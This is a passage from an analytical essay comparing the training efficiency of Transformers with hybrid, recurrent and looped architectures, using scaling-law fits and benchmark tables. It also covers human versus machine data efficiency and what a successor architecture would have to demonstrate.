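| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 55.2 | 20.4 | 10.2 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 43.9 | 49.0 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

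The hybrid kept its advantage in knowledge but fell behind in mathematics and, by the end, in reasoning. The cause may be the post-training data, which had been chosen for Olmo 3, rather than the architecture. The software also caused problems. Small rounding errors seemed to build up over the recurrent updates, and the hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the team switched off a standard optimization. Switching it off slowed the hybrid's text generation to between 0.5 and 0.9 times the speed of Olmo 3's. A developer who cares about the finished assistant would have good reason to hesitate, even though the hybrid saves a third of the training tokens.

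### xLSTM without attention

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2-style Transformers with a version of xLSTM that is also a linear RNN but uses no attention. The 672 training runs covered models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, datasets from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and compute budgets up to 8.5 × 10²² operations, nearly a million times the compute of the largest LSTM run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

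xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every compute budget. For a given budget, the best models of both architectures trained on about the same number of tokens, but the best xLSTM was larger. Its layers need less compute per token than attention does on passages of 8,192 tokens, so the same budget allows more parameters. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size for the best models, both architectures fell close to a single line.

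So the study mainly shows an advantage in compute. It also implies some saving in data, because an xLSTM matches a Transformer's loss with a smaller compute budget, and smaller budgets go with fewer tokens. Beck and colleagues don't report that saving, and it would depend on the length of the passages, because attention takes a larger share of the Transformer's compute in longer ones.

The Transformers may also have been at a disadvantage, because both architectures used a training recipe developed for xLSTM. Three of the five researchers work at NXAI, which publishes xLSTM software. The study measured only loss. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, an earlier xLSTM with seven billion parameters, trained on about 2 trillion tokens, scored 34 per cent on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25. RecurrentGemma, a Google model that combines recurrence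 with short-range attention, scored 50 after training on a similar amount of text. The two models were trained on different data, so the architecture may not explain the gap, but a low loss in a scaling study doesn't guarantee a capable model.

### Which companies use hybrids?

Several large developers have adopted hybrids anyway. Merrill and colleagues list Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba, Kimi Linear from Moonshot AI, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which were trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. Kimi Linear, like Olmo Hybrid, has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. Nemotron-H uses attention in only 8 per cent of its layers.

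In 2025 MiniMax, another Chinese developer, switched from a hybrid in its M1 model back to full attention in its next model, M2. The company had found that its large hybrids were weaker at multi-step reasoning. Olmo Hybrid's results after post-training suggest a similar weakness.

Adoption is weak evidence of sample efficiency, because a company could choose a hybrid that learns no faster than a Transformer just to lower the cost of running it on long conversations and documents. At 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer of Olmo 3's size stores 268 million numbers, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 0.55 million, 485 times fewer. Grouped-query attention, which many Transformers use, reduces the difference to 121 times.

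### Looping and growing a Transformer

Other researchers have kept attention and changed how the model uses its layers. Chen and colleagues divide a Transformer into a prelude that processes the input, a core that can run several times, and a coda that makes the prediction. If the prelude has two layers, the core three and the coda three, and the core runs twice, each token passes through 2 + 2×3 + 3 = 11 layers, although the model stores only eight.

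Before each pass through the core and again before the coda, they apply what they call a boundary operator:

BO(h, e) = Norm(h) + a·e

Here h is the vector that the layers have built up so far, e is the prelude's output and a is a constant. In an ordinary Transformer, every layer adds to h, so h keeps growing and each later layer changes it proportionally less, until the deepest layers may have almost no effect. Rescaling h lets later layers have a larger effect, and adding e gives them information about the input again.

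In model growth, the network becomes deeper partway through training. Chen and colleagues begin with two passes through the core and switch to four after half to four fifths of the run. If the passes share weights, the model runs the same core more often. For separate weights, they copy the trained core and then train the copies independently, which also adds parameters. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so growth is meant to avoid spending compute on depth before the model can use it.

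They tuned every design separately and trained each at a range of sizes on fresh web text. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain over a standard Transformer. The values for the core that runs twice, and the first value for the growing shared core, follow from ratios that Chen and colleagues report.

| Design | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOPs | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper, narrower Transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
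| Boundary operator, core runs once | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Shared core runs twice | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Two separate cores | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Shared core grows from two to four passes | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Separate cores grow from two to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

All the designs with the boundary operator gain more at the larger budget, as expected from a better scaling exponent. The fitted exponent was 0.1168 for growth with separate cores and 0.1113 for the standard Transformer. These are compute exponents, so the result is compatible with the theory that text determines the data exponent. When the researchers made models wider but not deeper, the boundary operator's gain stopped growing, which fits their explanation that the operator helps by making deep layers useful.

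Looping itself contributed very little. Running a shared core twice gave a gain of 1.26 at 10²⁰ operations, almost the same as the 1.25 from the boundary operator alone. Growth and separate weights account for the rest of the improvement.

To test their formula at a larger scale, Chen and colleagues trained one model that grew to 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They estimate its gain at 1.8 and project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. They did not train a standard Transformer with the same number of operations, so the estimate of 1.8 relies on an extrapolation of the standard Transformer's loss. If the standard Transformer also did better than predicted, the gain would be smaller.

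Very little of this gain comes from using less text. The best growing models train on seven or eight tokens per initial parameter, while the standard Transformer in these experiments does best with five. At these ratios, the 7.4-billion-parameter model needed about 35 billion tokens, roughly a fifth fewer than the 43 billion or so that a standard Transformer would need to reach the same loss. With equal compute, the growing model uses slightly more text than the standard one.

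### The comparison with GPT-3

Chen and colleagues also report that their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with roughly one-twentieth of the training compute. The two models scored 0.387 and 0.385 on CORE, a set of 22 language tests. GPT-3 13B took 2.3 × 10²² operations to train.

Most of that factor comes from other progress since 2020. Measured by loss, the growing model's gain over a modern standard Transformer was only a factor of 1.8. Measured by test score, Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.5 to 3.5 times at the scores the various GPT-3 models reached. A modern Transformer without growth would then match GPT-3 13B with about one-eighth to one-fifth of the compute that GPT-3 13B used.

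One reason is that the new model trained on better text, from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Switching to it from ordinary FineWeb pages improved the result by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 with the same architecture, and GPT-3's text was older than either. The standard Transformer in these experiments also uses rotary position encoding, SwiGLU and Muon, a recent optimizer that reduced compute by about 40 per cent in other studies. GPT-3's CORE score is an estimate from a different evaluation. The paper calls the factor of 20 "indicative rather than a controlled comparison", but its abstract includes the figure, and a reader could easily credit all of it to the architecture.

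### Does looping help or hurt?

On fresh text, repeating the same layers seems to waste compute. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models in which every token passed through 20 layers. In the ordinary Transformer, all 20 layers were different. The other models ran a shared block of layers two, four or eight times, and the block was shorter when it was repeated more. This kept compute per token almost the same but cut the number of stored parameters by up to a factor of 3.2.

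They extended the usual scaling law with one new number, φ:

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters that each token passes through once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of times the block runs. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra runs would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, running a block four times is as good as having 4^0.46, or about 1.9, different blocks, but takes the compute of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

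At equal compute, more repetition always meant a higher loss. With four passes, the loss was 0.05 to 0.08 higher across the main experiments and 0.061 higher in a test at about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. According to Schwethelm and colleagues' fit for the ordinary Transformer, an ordinary Transformer could have matched the looped one with roughly half the compute. Hyperconnections, which add parallel paths for information between the loops, raised φ to 0.65, but repeating a block was still worse than using different blocks.

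These results agree with Chen and colleagues' more than the headlines suggest. In both studies, separate weights beat shared weights at equal compute on fresh text. Chen's looped models still beat the standard Transformer because they had the boundary operator and it did not. Chen's looped models also used only two passes, or grew to four late in training, whereas Schwethelm and colleagues' used up to eight from the start.

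Looping looks much better when models are compared at equal stored parameters instead of equal compute. The 410-million-parameter model with four passes learned more from the same tokens than an ordinary model of its size would have, because it did more computation on each token. Whether looped models are sample-efficient therefore depends on which comparison is used. Loss may also understate the benefits of looping. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models were worse at predicting text and recalling facts but equal or better on reasoning tests.

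### Looping over repeated text

Looping helps in a different way when text is so scarce that training must repeat it. In their experiment with ten passes over 100 million tokens, Chen and colleagues compared using more compute to enlarge the model with using it to run the model's core more times. A larger model soon began to overfit. More loops delayed overfitting, apparently because it depends on how many parameters a model stores and not on how many layers it runs. The best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest.

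The standard model needed 2.2 times as much compute as the looped one. The comparison was fair in that the standard model also had the boundary operator and the researchers had retuned its regularization at every size. At the three largest budgets, cores with separate weights did worse than a shared core, the opposite of the result on fresh text.

This setting is the closest to a real data shortage, but the looped model saved compute rather than text. The comparison also left out ensembles, which gave Kim and colleagues their largest data savings. A looped model might add to those savings or only replace part of them.

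### HRM-Text

The most striking claim for a looped model comes from HRM-Text, a 2026 model with one billion parameters. According to Chen and colleagues, training it from scratch on 40 billion tokens cost about $1,500, and it was competitive on reasoning tests with open models of two to seven billion parameters. Olmo 3 7B trained on about 150 times as many tokens.

HRM-Text, however, was trained on instructions paired with responses, some of them synthetic, and its objective was to complete the task rather than to predict raw text. Most models see such material mainly after a long period of general training. A model trained to answer questions from the start should do well on tests made of questions, whatever its architecture. Synthetic responses also usually come from larger models, and the count of 40 billion tokens leaves out the data used to train those models. To isolate the effect of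 looping, someone would have to train an ordinary Transformer on the same 40 billion tokens with the same objective.

### How do these gains compare with the Transformer's?

The table compares the measured gains with those of the Transformer over the LSTM. A gain below 1 means the newer design needs more than the older one. The data figures for the LSTM comparison are the earlier rough estimates from the compute gaps.

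| Change | Where measured | Gain in compute | Gain in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 | About 2.8 |
| LSTM to Transformer | Loss of 4.4, partly extrapolated | 29 | About 5.4 |
| Transformer to Olmo Hybrid | Web-text loss, 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Transformer to Olmo Hybrid | MMLU, 7 billion parameters | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Transformer to xLSTM | Up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs | Above 1, size not reported | Not reported |
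| Boundary operator | 10²⁰ FLOPs | 1.25 | Not reported |
| Growth with shared weights | 10²⁰ FLOPs | 1.36 | Not reported |
| Growth with separate weights | 10²⁰ FLOPs | 1.55 | Not reported |
| Growth with separate weights | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, partly extrapolated | 1.8 | About 1.2 |
| Growth with separate weights | 10²⁵ FLOPs, projected | 2.7 | Not reported |
| Looping, ten passes over the text | 100 million tokens | 2.2 | Not measured |
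| Looping, four passes at equal depth | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | About 0.5 | Not reported |

Olmo Hybrid has the largest measured saving in fresh text. Its better figure, a factor of 2.0 on MMLU, is still below the factor of 2.8 estimated for the Transformer over the LSTM in very small models. However, the new designs are compared with a stronger baseline, because the Transformer has been refined for years and the LSTM in those experiments was a plain one.

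The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also nearly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute in the text experiments, while the advantage of model growth rises by only about 11 per cent. At that rate, the advantage of model growth would increase from a factor of 1.6 at 10²⁰ operations on FineWeb-Edu to a factor of ten after roughly 18 more tenfold increases in compute.

Developers could try to combine the designs, since nothing prevents a hybrid from growing during training. If Olmo Hybrid's gain of 1.5 and the growing model's 1.8 were independent, they would multiply to cut compute by a factor of 2.7. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements to the Transformer achieved much less together than their separate gains implied, so the real figure would probably be lower.

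## What does the gap between human and machine learning show?

Developers train large models on somewhere between 10,000 and a million times as many words as a person needs to become fluent and competent, so learners much more efficient than today's models must be possible. Making a Transformer bigger would close only a small part of this gap. But people also differ from Transformers in their inherited biases, senses, goals and computation per word, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences from the effect of architecture.

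### Counting the words

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over the roughly 100,000 waking hours in 18 years, that makes 200 million words. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so his phrase "close to a million fold" fits only the upper part of his range. He also treats words and tokens as the same. At 1.4 tokens per word, a person meets 280 million tokens, and the ratios fall to about 36,000 and 360,000.

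Other estimates of a person's exposure differ more than that. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) puts it at 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for early development. The table shows how the gap changes. It does not convert words to tokens.

| Words a person has met | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
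|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 times as much | 1,000,000 times as much |
| 200 million | 50,000 times | 500,000 times |
| 1 billion | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |

These ratios compare how much text each learner received, not how much each needs to reach the same performance. A leading model can supply far more facts, in more languages, than any adult. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that even GPT-2 seems to beat people at predicting the next token. A model that only had to match one adult would presumably need less text, but nobody knows how much less.

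The gap between human and machine learning seems to be small for grammar and much larger for knowledge and reasoning. Transformers in the BabyLM challenge judge grammar fairly well after training on 100 million words. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

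### What could size alone do?

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, so the brain's size may help explain why people learn from so little data, though the standard scaling law limits how much it can explain.

At the compute-optimal point, the size penalty A/N^α is β/α times the data penalty B/D^β. The reducible loss is the sum of the two:

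L − E = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β

Now let the model become infinitely large while the loss stays the same. The size penalty vanishes, so the data penalty can grow until it equals the whole of the old reducible loss. If D′ is the amount of data the infinite model needs, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β

and the saving in data is

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving does not depend on A, B, E or the size of the original model. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. A factor of 8.5 would shrink a gap of 50,000 to about 6,000. Patel's ratio of synapses to parameters is 20, and a model only 20 times larger than the original would save a factor of about 4.5.

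Other fits give other answers.

| Source of the exponents | α | β | Data saving from infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 |
| Merrill and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.22 | 23 |

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) collects published values of β/α, which range from 0.82 to 2.70 for web text. With β held at 0.28, these ratios give savings by a factor of 8.5 to 107. The highest ratio comes from Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice on model size, so 107 is the least credible of these figures.

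A small enough β could close the whole gap. If the two exponents are equal, the saving is 2^(1/β), which reaches 50,000 when β is about 0.064. Hestness and colleagues' value for language, 0.0656, is close to that, but it is probably an underestimate.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes a compute-optimal model. Patel's figures of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens happen to meet this assumption, since they give 20 tokens per parameter. Small models trained on far more tokens per parameter could save more data by being larger. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, an infinitely large model would match the predicted loss of Llama 3 8B with about 90 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, a 166-fold reduction. Part of the apparent gap therefore comes from developers choosing small models that take little compute to run. But 90 billion tokens is still over 300 times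 what a person encounters.

The formula also adds the two penalties as separate terms. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, notes that this form assumes model size and data do not interact. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fits a different law, in which the data exponent changes with model size. Under such a law, the saving from infinite size would not be a fixed number.

A brain is also far outside the range of the experiments. If each synapse counts as a parameter, a person receives about three tokens per million parameters. The five runs with the least data for their size all had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted these runs badly and left them out of their main fit. These runs had losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of other models with similar compute.

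The exponents describe one way of training. Kim and colleagues tested better methods on 200 million tokens, close to a person's lifetime exposure to language. The ordinary recipe reached a loss of 3.75. With strong regularization, they estimated a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model and 3.17 for infinitely many such models averaged together. They estimated from their fits that the loss with unlimited data would be about 1.9, so regularization, size and averaging together would remove only about a third of the reducible loss.

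Gwern proposes a more radical change, which is to train enormous networks on small, varied datasets with very high learning rates. This might push them towards solutions that generalize as people do. He labels the idea "unlikely", and testing it properly would take a model with trillions of parameters.

### Did evolution do the training?

Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a newborn's brain, while a language model starts from random numbers. Patel argues that the human genome is nonetheless too small to contain anything like a trained model. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its roughly 3 billion letters, at two bits each, take up only 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The genome therefore cannot specify the strength of each synapse, so people must learn most of what they know within their lifetimes.

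A short description can still give a model a useful head start. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a Transformer on 160 million tokens of grid patterns, generated by simple random rules, before training it on language. It then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and finished with up to 6 per cent lower perplexity. Starting instead with ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text helped less. The program that generates the patterns would easily fit in a genome, but the gain is tiny compared with a factor of 50,000.

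In 2018 Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple video game, either in its original form or with familiar features disguised. When players could no longer recognize objects, the time they took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. In tests on a smaller game, a learning program without the players' expectations was largely unaffected by most of the changes. Much of the players' apparently fast learning was evidently knowledge they already had. The experiment can't separate what they inherited from what they had learned as children.

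Patel thinks evolution mostly found good settings and loss functions, which define what training optimizes. If so, the genome encodes a learning method that engineers could in principle copy without repeating evolution. But that method need not be an architecture, since a better loss function might work just as well in a Transformer.

### Senses and earlier experience

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from measurements of guinea-pig cells, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second to the brain. That comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the waking hours of the first 12 years, with a small allowance for the second eye. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at four bits per token, so a child would receive 15 times as much information through vision alone.

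That total is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eye sends is predictable from the moment before, as Gwern points out, and a person who looks at a wall for an hour learns almost nothing. Patel's own estimate for all the senses up to adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At four bits per token, that is at least several hundred times less than the retinal estimate. Because the estimates differ so much, the abilities of people who lack a sense are better evidence.

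Blind people lack the largest stream of sensory data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the volume of visual data can't explain why people learn efficiently. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words. He gives no measurement to support this, and a child in a fluent signing family could see as much language as a hearing child hears.

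A modest amount of experience with objects and people could still help. A blind child, for example, handles a cup while hearing the word "cup". *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) argues that such grounding leaves less to learn from language alone. But Gwern observes that, as of 2024, adding images to language models' training had not greatly changed their scaling exponents.

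Children can also choose what to learn, by asking questions or trying things out. This might explain the entire gap if they always picked the most informative example, since such a learner could in theory improve exponentially with data instead of following a power law. But children do not choose nearly that well. Gwern mentions that they watch the same video hundreds of times, and that as a boy he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit to hear the sound effect.

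Earlier experience matters most in comparisons of single skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, after some 16 years of learning how objects move. Patel counts those years too and still finds that Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. But their models have to be small enough to run in a car, and small models need more data. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. Byrnes argues that no known general algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He is right that nobody has shown one, though that test has yet to be run at the scale of a brain.

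### Rehearsal and computation

People replay memories and imagine the results of actions, which lets them learn several times from one experience. Some artificial systems do the same. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan. It also reprocesses old experience as that model improves. Starting with no knowledge of the world, it reached a median score of 1.29 after about two hours of play per game, on a scale where 1 is the human baseline. It beat that baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games.

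Artificial networks can be about as sample-efficient as people in a small, closed world, but they still fail badly at games that require long exploration with few rewards. In Private Eye, EfficientZero V2 scored 100 points, while the human baseline was about 70,000.

Text has no equally good equivalent yet. Yang and colleagues came closest in 2025 by training a model to write new documents from related ones in its own training set. Adding these documents to the training data produced up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have produced. The method takes extra computation for every real document.

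People may also learn from less data by using more computation on each token. One rough estimate puts the brain's computation up to adulthood at 3 × 10²³ operations, about half of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Spread over 280 million tokens, that is about 10¹⁵ operations per token, some 2,500 times as many as Chinchilla used. The estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and much of the brain's work goes into seeing and moving. But if even a tenth of the brain's computation helps with language, a person uses far more computation per token than a language model does in training.

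### How much does each new skill take?

Much of the gap might disappear if we treated pretraining as the model's equivalent of evolution and childhood. In-context learning, in which a trained model learns from material in its prompt, can look as quick as human learning. A model can often use a new notation after one example, and Gwern cites an experiment in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book.

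Patel answers that even after pretraining, models need a lot of data to learn each additional skill. He says that companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for ordinary tasks such as polishing a Word document. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does it once or twice.

This comparison is fairer than comparing total word counts, because both learners start with general knowledge, but the evidence for it is weaker. Patel infers how much data models need from how much companies buy, but a company that serves millions of customers wants its model to be reliable on unusual cases as well as competent on ordinary ones. He cites no experiment that measures how much worse a model would be with three experts instead of 300. The model also generates the repeated attempts itself,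 so they depend more on computation than on human data.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, made a more careful comparison. He analysed repeated parents' reports on the words that 1,841 children could say, at ages from 8 to 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

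t^κ

where t is the child's age. If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. Frank estimated κ at 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" a day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. He measured how quickly each word became predictable as the training data grew. The equivalent of κ was close to 1, and the models showed no acceleration. Since the models learned from the same kind of speech that children hear, its simple wording is unlikely to explain the children's advantage.

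Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and the words they already know help them work out new ones. Frank's data can't separate these causes. Parents' reports also partly measure how well a child can speak, so some of the acceleration may come from better pronunciation. His models were too small, and trained on too little text, to develop in-context learning, the closest a Transformer comes to learning how to learn. In-context learning typically appears only after training on far more data than a child receives, so it makes later learning more efficient but doesn't explain how children learn efficiently before that point.

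If children's returns do accelerate, the constant data exponent that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from text does not apply to every learner. But a child's vocabulary and a model's next-token loss are different measures, and children don't learn only from text.

### Byrnes's view of the brain

Byrnes estimated that algorithms other than the Transformer had brought only a tenfold gain since 2018, but he believes the brain uses a far better algorithm. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a nearly uniform learning system that starts out random. People with the same brain design learned to farm and later to build rockets. Because the genome that specifies this design is small, he expects the underlying algorithm to be fairly simple. He thinks it builds a model of the world and plans with it, rather than imitating human text.

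*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information that can't be compressed further. It concludes that a gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and suggests that one card might even be enough to train it.

If Byrnes is right about storage, brain size explains less of the gap, because 100 trillion synapses would not be equivalent to 100 trillion parameters. His low estimate of the computation needed is a separate claim, based mainly on what he thinks the brain computes, not on how few words people need. A learner could need little data but a great deal of computation, as most of the methods that save data in experiments do.

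Nobody has worked out the cortex's algorithm, despite decades of research. Gwern adds that none of the many brain-inspired learning rules proposed since 1949 has done better than backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. Human brains also look like enlarged primate brains, with no obvious new mechanism. This gives reason to doubt that a better algorithm will be easy to copy from biology, but it doesn't show that the brain lacks one.

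### How much of the gap could be architecture?

The known ways of saving data are far from enough to close the gap. In the NanoGPT Slowrun, repetition, regularization, large models and ensembles together cut the data needed by a factor of about 10. Olmo Hybrid's architecture saved a factor of 1.5 to 2, and Lee and colleagues' artificial patterns saved about 1.5. If all these savings multiplied fully, which is unlikely, the total would be a factor of about 30. That would reduce a gap of 50,000 to about 1,700, and the smallest gap in the table, 10,000, to just over 300.

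A better architecture could in principle account for anywhere from very little to all of that remainder. Some of it exists only because leading models learn much more than one person does. Biases, senses, rehearsal and the training objective could each explain a large share. *Once Upon a Time* argues that next-word prediction needs several exposures to each word and that models may need higher-level feedback to learn from less. GPT-BERT's lead over GPT-2 in BabyLM may also come partly from its objective.

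Human learning is therefore good evidence that learning from far less data is possible, but only weak evidence that a new architecture would be enough. The factors behind the gap may also depend on one another. For instance, a planning objective might help only in a network that can keep updating its model of the world. In that case, neither factor would account for a fixed share of the gap.

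## What would a successor have to demonstrate?

A successor to the Transformer would have to beat a carefully tuned Transformer on the same data, keep its lead across at least a thousandfold range of training compute, and still be ahead after post-training. No challenger has yet shown all of this. Several well-funded start-ups say they are moving beyond the Transformer, but they have published little that would let outsiders check their claims.

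### Eight requirements

| What it would establish | What the challenger needs |
|---|---|
| A gain at one size | A current Transformer as the baseline, tuned as carefully as the challenger |
| A gain at one size | The same training text, tokenized the same way |
| A gain that lasts as models grow | Runs of both architectures across at least three orders of magnitude of compute |
| A gain that lasts as models grow | A scaling exponent for each architecture, with its uncertainty |
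| A gain that lasts as models grow | A prediction made in advance and checked by a larger run |
| A usable replacement | A saving in real training time as well as in operations |
| A usable replacement | A lead that survives post-training |
| A usable replacement | Replication by people with no stake in the result |

The baseline needs careful tuning because tuning can matter more than a new design. When Melis and colleagues retuned the LSTM in 2017, it outperformed two newer recurrent designs that had seemed clearly better. The baseline also has to be recent. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, a modern Transformer was 1.3 to 2.7 times as efficient as an early one, so a challenger that only matched the modern version could appear as much as 2.7 times as efficient if it were compared with the early one.

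In Patel and Han's tests, newer text datasets improved results much more than newer model recipes did. A company that changes both at once can't tell how much the architecture contributed.

The runs have to cover a wide range of compute because exponents differ by so little. Suppose the reducible loss of each run is uncertain by 1 per cent, because of its random starting point or imperfect tuning. Two runs that differ tenfold in compute determine an exponent only to within about 0.006. Chen and colleagues' best growing model had an exponent 0.0055 above the standard Transformer's, so this test could easily miss the difference. With runs that differ a thousandfold, the error falls to about 0.002, and extra runs in between reduce it further.

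A fitted line is still a guess about models that nobody has trained. Researchers can test it by publishing a predicted gain and then training larger models of both the old and new designs. Tian and colleagues did this for mixtures of experts, while Chen and colleagues trained only the new design at their largest size.

A well-funded company could afford these experiments. A run of 10²² operations costs about $17,000, so ten tuning runs for each of the two architectures would cost about $340,000. A final pair of runs at 10²⁴ operations would add about $3.4 million.

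Training time should be measured separately because a new design may need fewer operations but use the hardware inefficiently. Post-training can also change the result, as it did for Olmo Hybrid, which fell behind its Transformer counterpart in mathematics. A fair test would use post-training data and settings chosen separately for each architecture, since data selected for a Transformer may not suit the new design.

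Replication matters because many published improvements do not carry over to other implementations, as Narang and colleagues found when they reimplemented earlier changes to the Transformer. Other groups can repeat a result only if they have the code or a full description of the model and its training.

The Transformer would have failed much of this test in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues compared two model sizes with other groups' published scores and did not fit an exponent, and a well-tuned LSTM translator later matched the Transformer's quality. But their model clearly trained faster, and outsiders soon rebuilt it, including Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech who worked on an open-source translation library. In a podcast interview (Potts 2022), Rush recalled that the Transformer was "obviously useful right away" for translation, but that he could not have foreseen its importance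 for the rest of machine learning. An architecture that fails some of the requirements may therefore still deserve more research, even if it is too early to change a forecast because of it.

### What is a gain worth in time?

Training budgets grow so fast that a moderate gain in efficiency is worth only a few months. If compute grows g-fold per year and a new design is m times as efficient, developers reach at once the performance that the old design would have reached after

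log m / log g

more years of growth. Gundlach and colleagues put g at 4.1 for notable models up to 2023, and Kim and colleagues use a similar figure of 4 for pretraining. The table also shows slower and faster growth, because the value of a gain depends on the rate after developers adopt the new design.

| Gain in compute | Budgets double every year | Budgets grow 4.1-fold | Budgets grow fivefold |
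|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (model growth at 10²⁰ FLOPs) | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 77 (LSTM to Transformer, extrapolated to 2017 budgets) | 6.3 years | 3.1 years | 2.7 years |

The same gain is equal to more months of compute growth when compute grows slowly. If a shortage of money, chips or electricity limited compute to doubling once a year, a twofold gain would equal a full year of growth instead of six months.

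A larger scaling exponent adds to the lead every year. Let γ be the Transformer's compute exponent, γ′ the new architecture's, and m the gain when developers switch. Their budgets now go to the new architecture, so t years of growth multiply the gain by g^(t·(γ′/γ − 1)). Converted into years, the lead is

log m / log g + t·(γ′/γ − 1)

The second term does not depend on how fast budgets grow. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, it adds three months to the lead each year. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, a design with an initial gain of 2 would start six months ahead and be about 21 months ahead after five years. If the exponents were equal, its lead would stay at six months.

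Chen and colleagues' exponents for model growth, 0.1168 against 0.1113, would add about 18 days per year. Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, would add nearly five months per year. Fitting errors can be larger than the 18-day effect. The two published fits to the Chinchilla experiments differ by the equivalent of 57 days per year, which could be mistaken for an architectural gain.

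By the same formula, savings in data are worth far more time, because the supply of web text grows by only an estimated 3 per cent per year, according to Kim and colleagues. At that rate, needing a third less text is equivalent to almost 14 years of growth in the supply. The practical value is smaller, because developers can already get more out of their text by training on it several times.

### What have the start-ups shown?

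Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects another architecture to bring "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies hoping for a similar gain.

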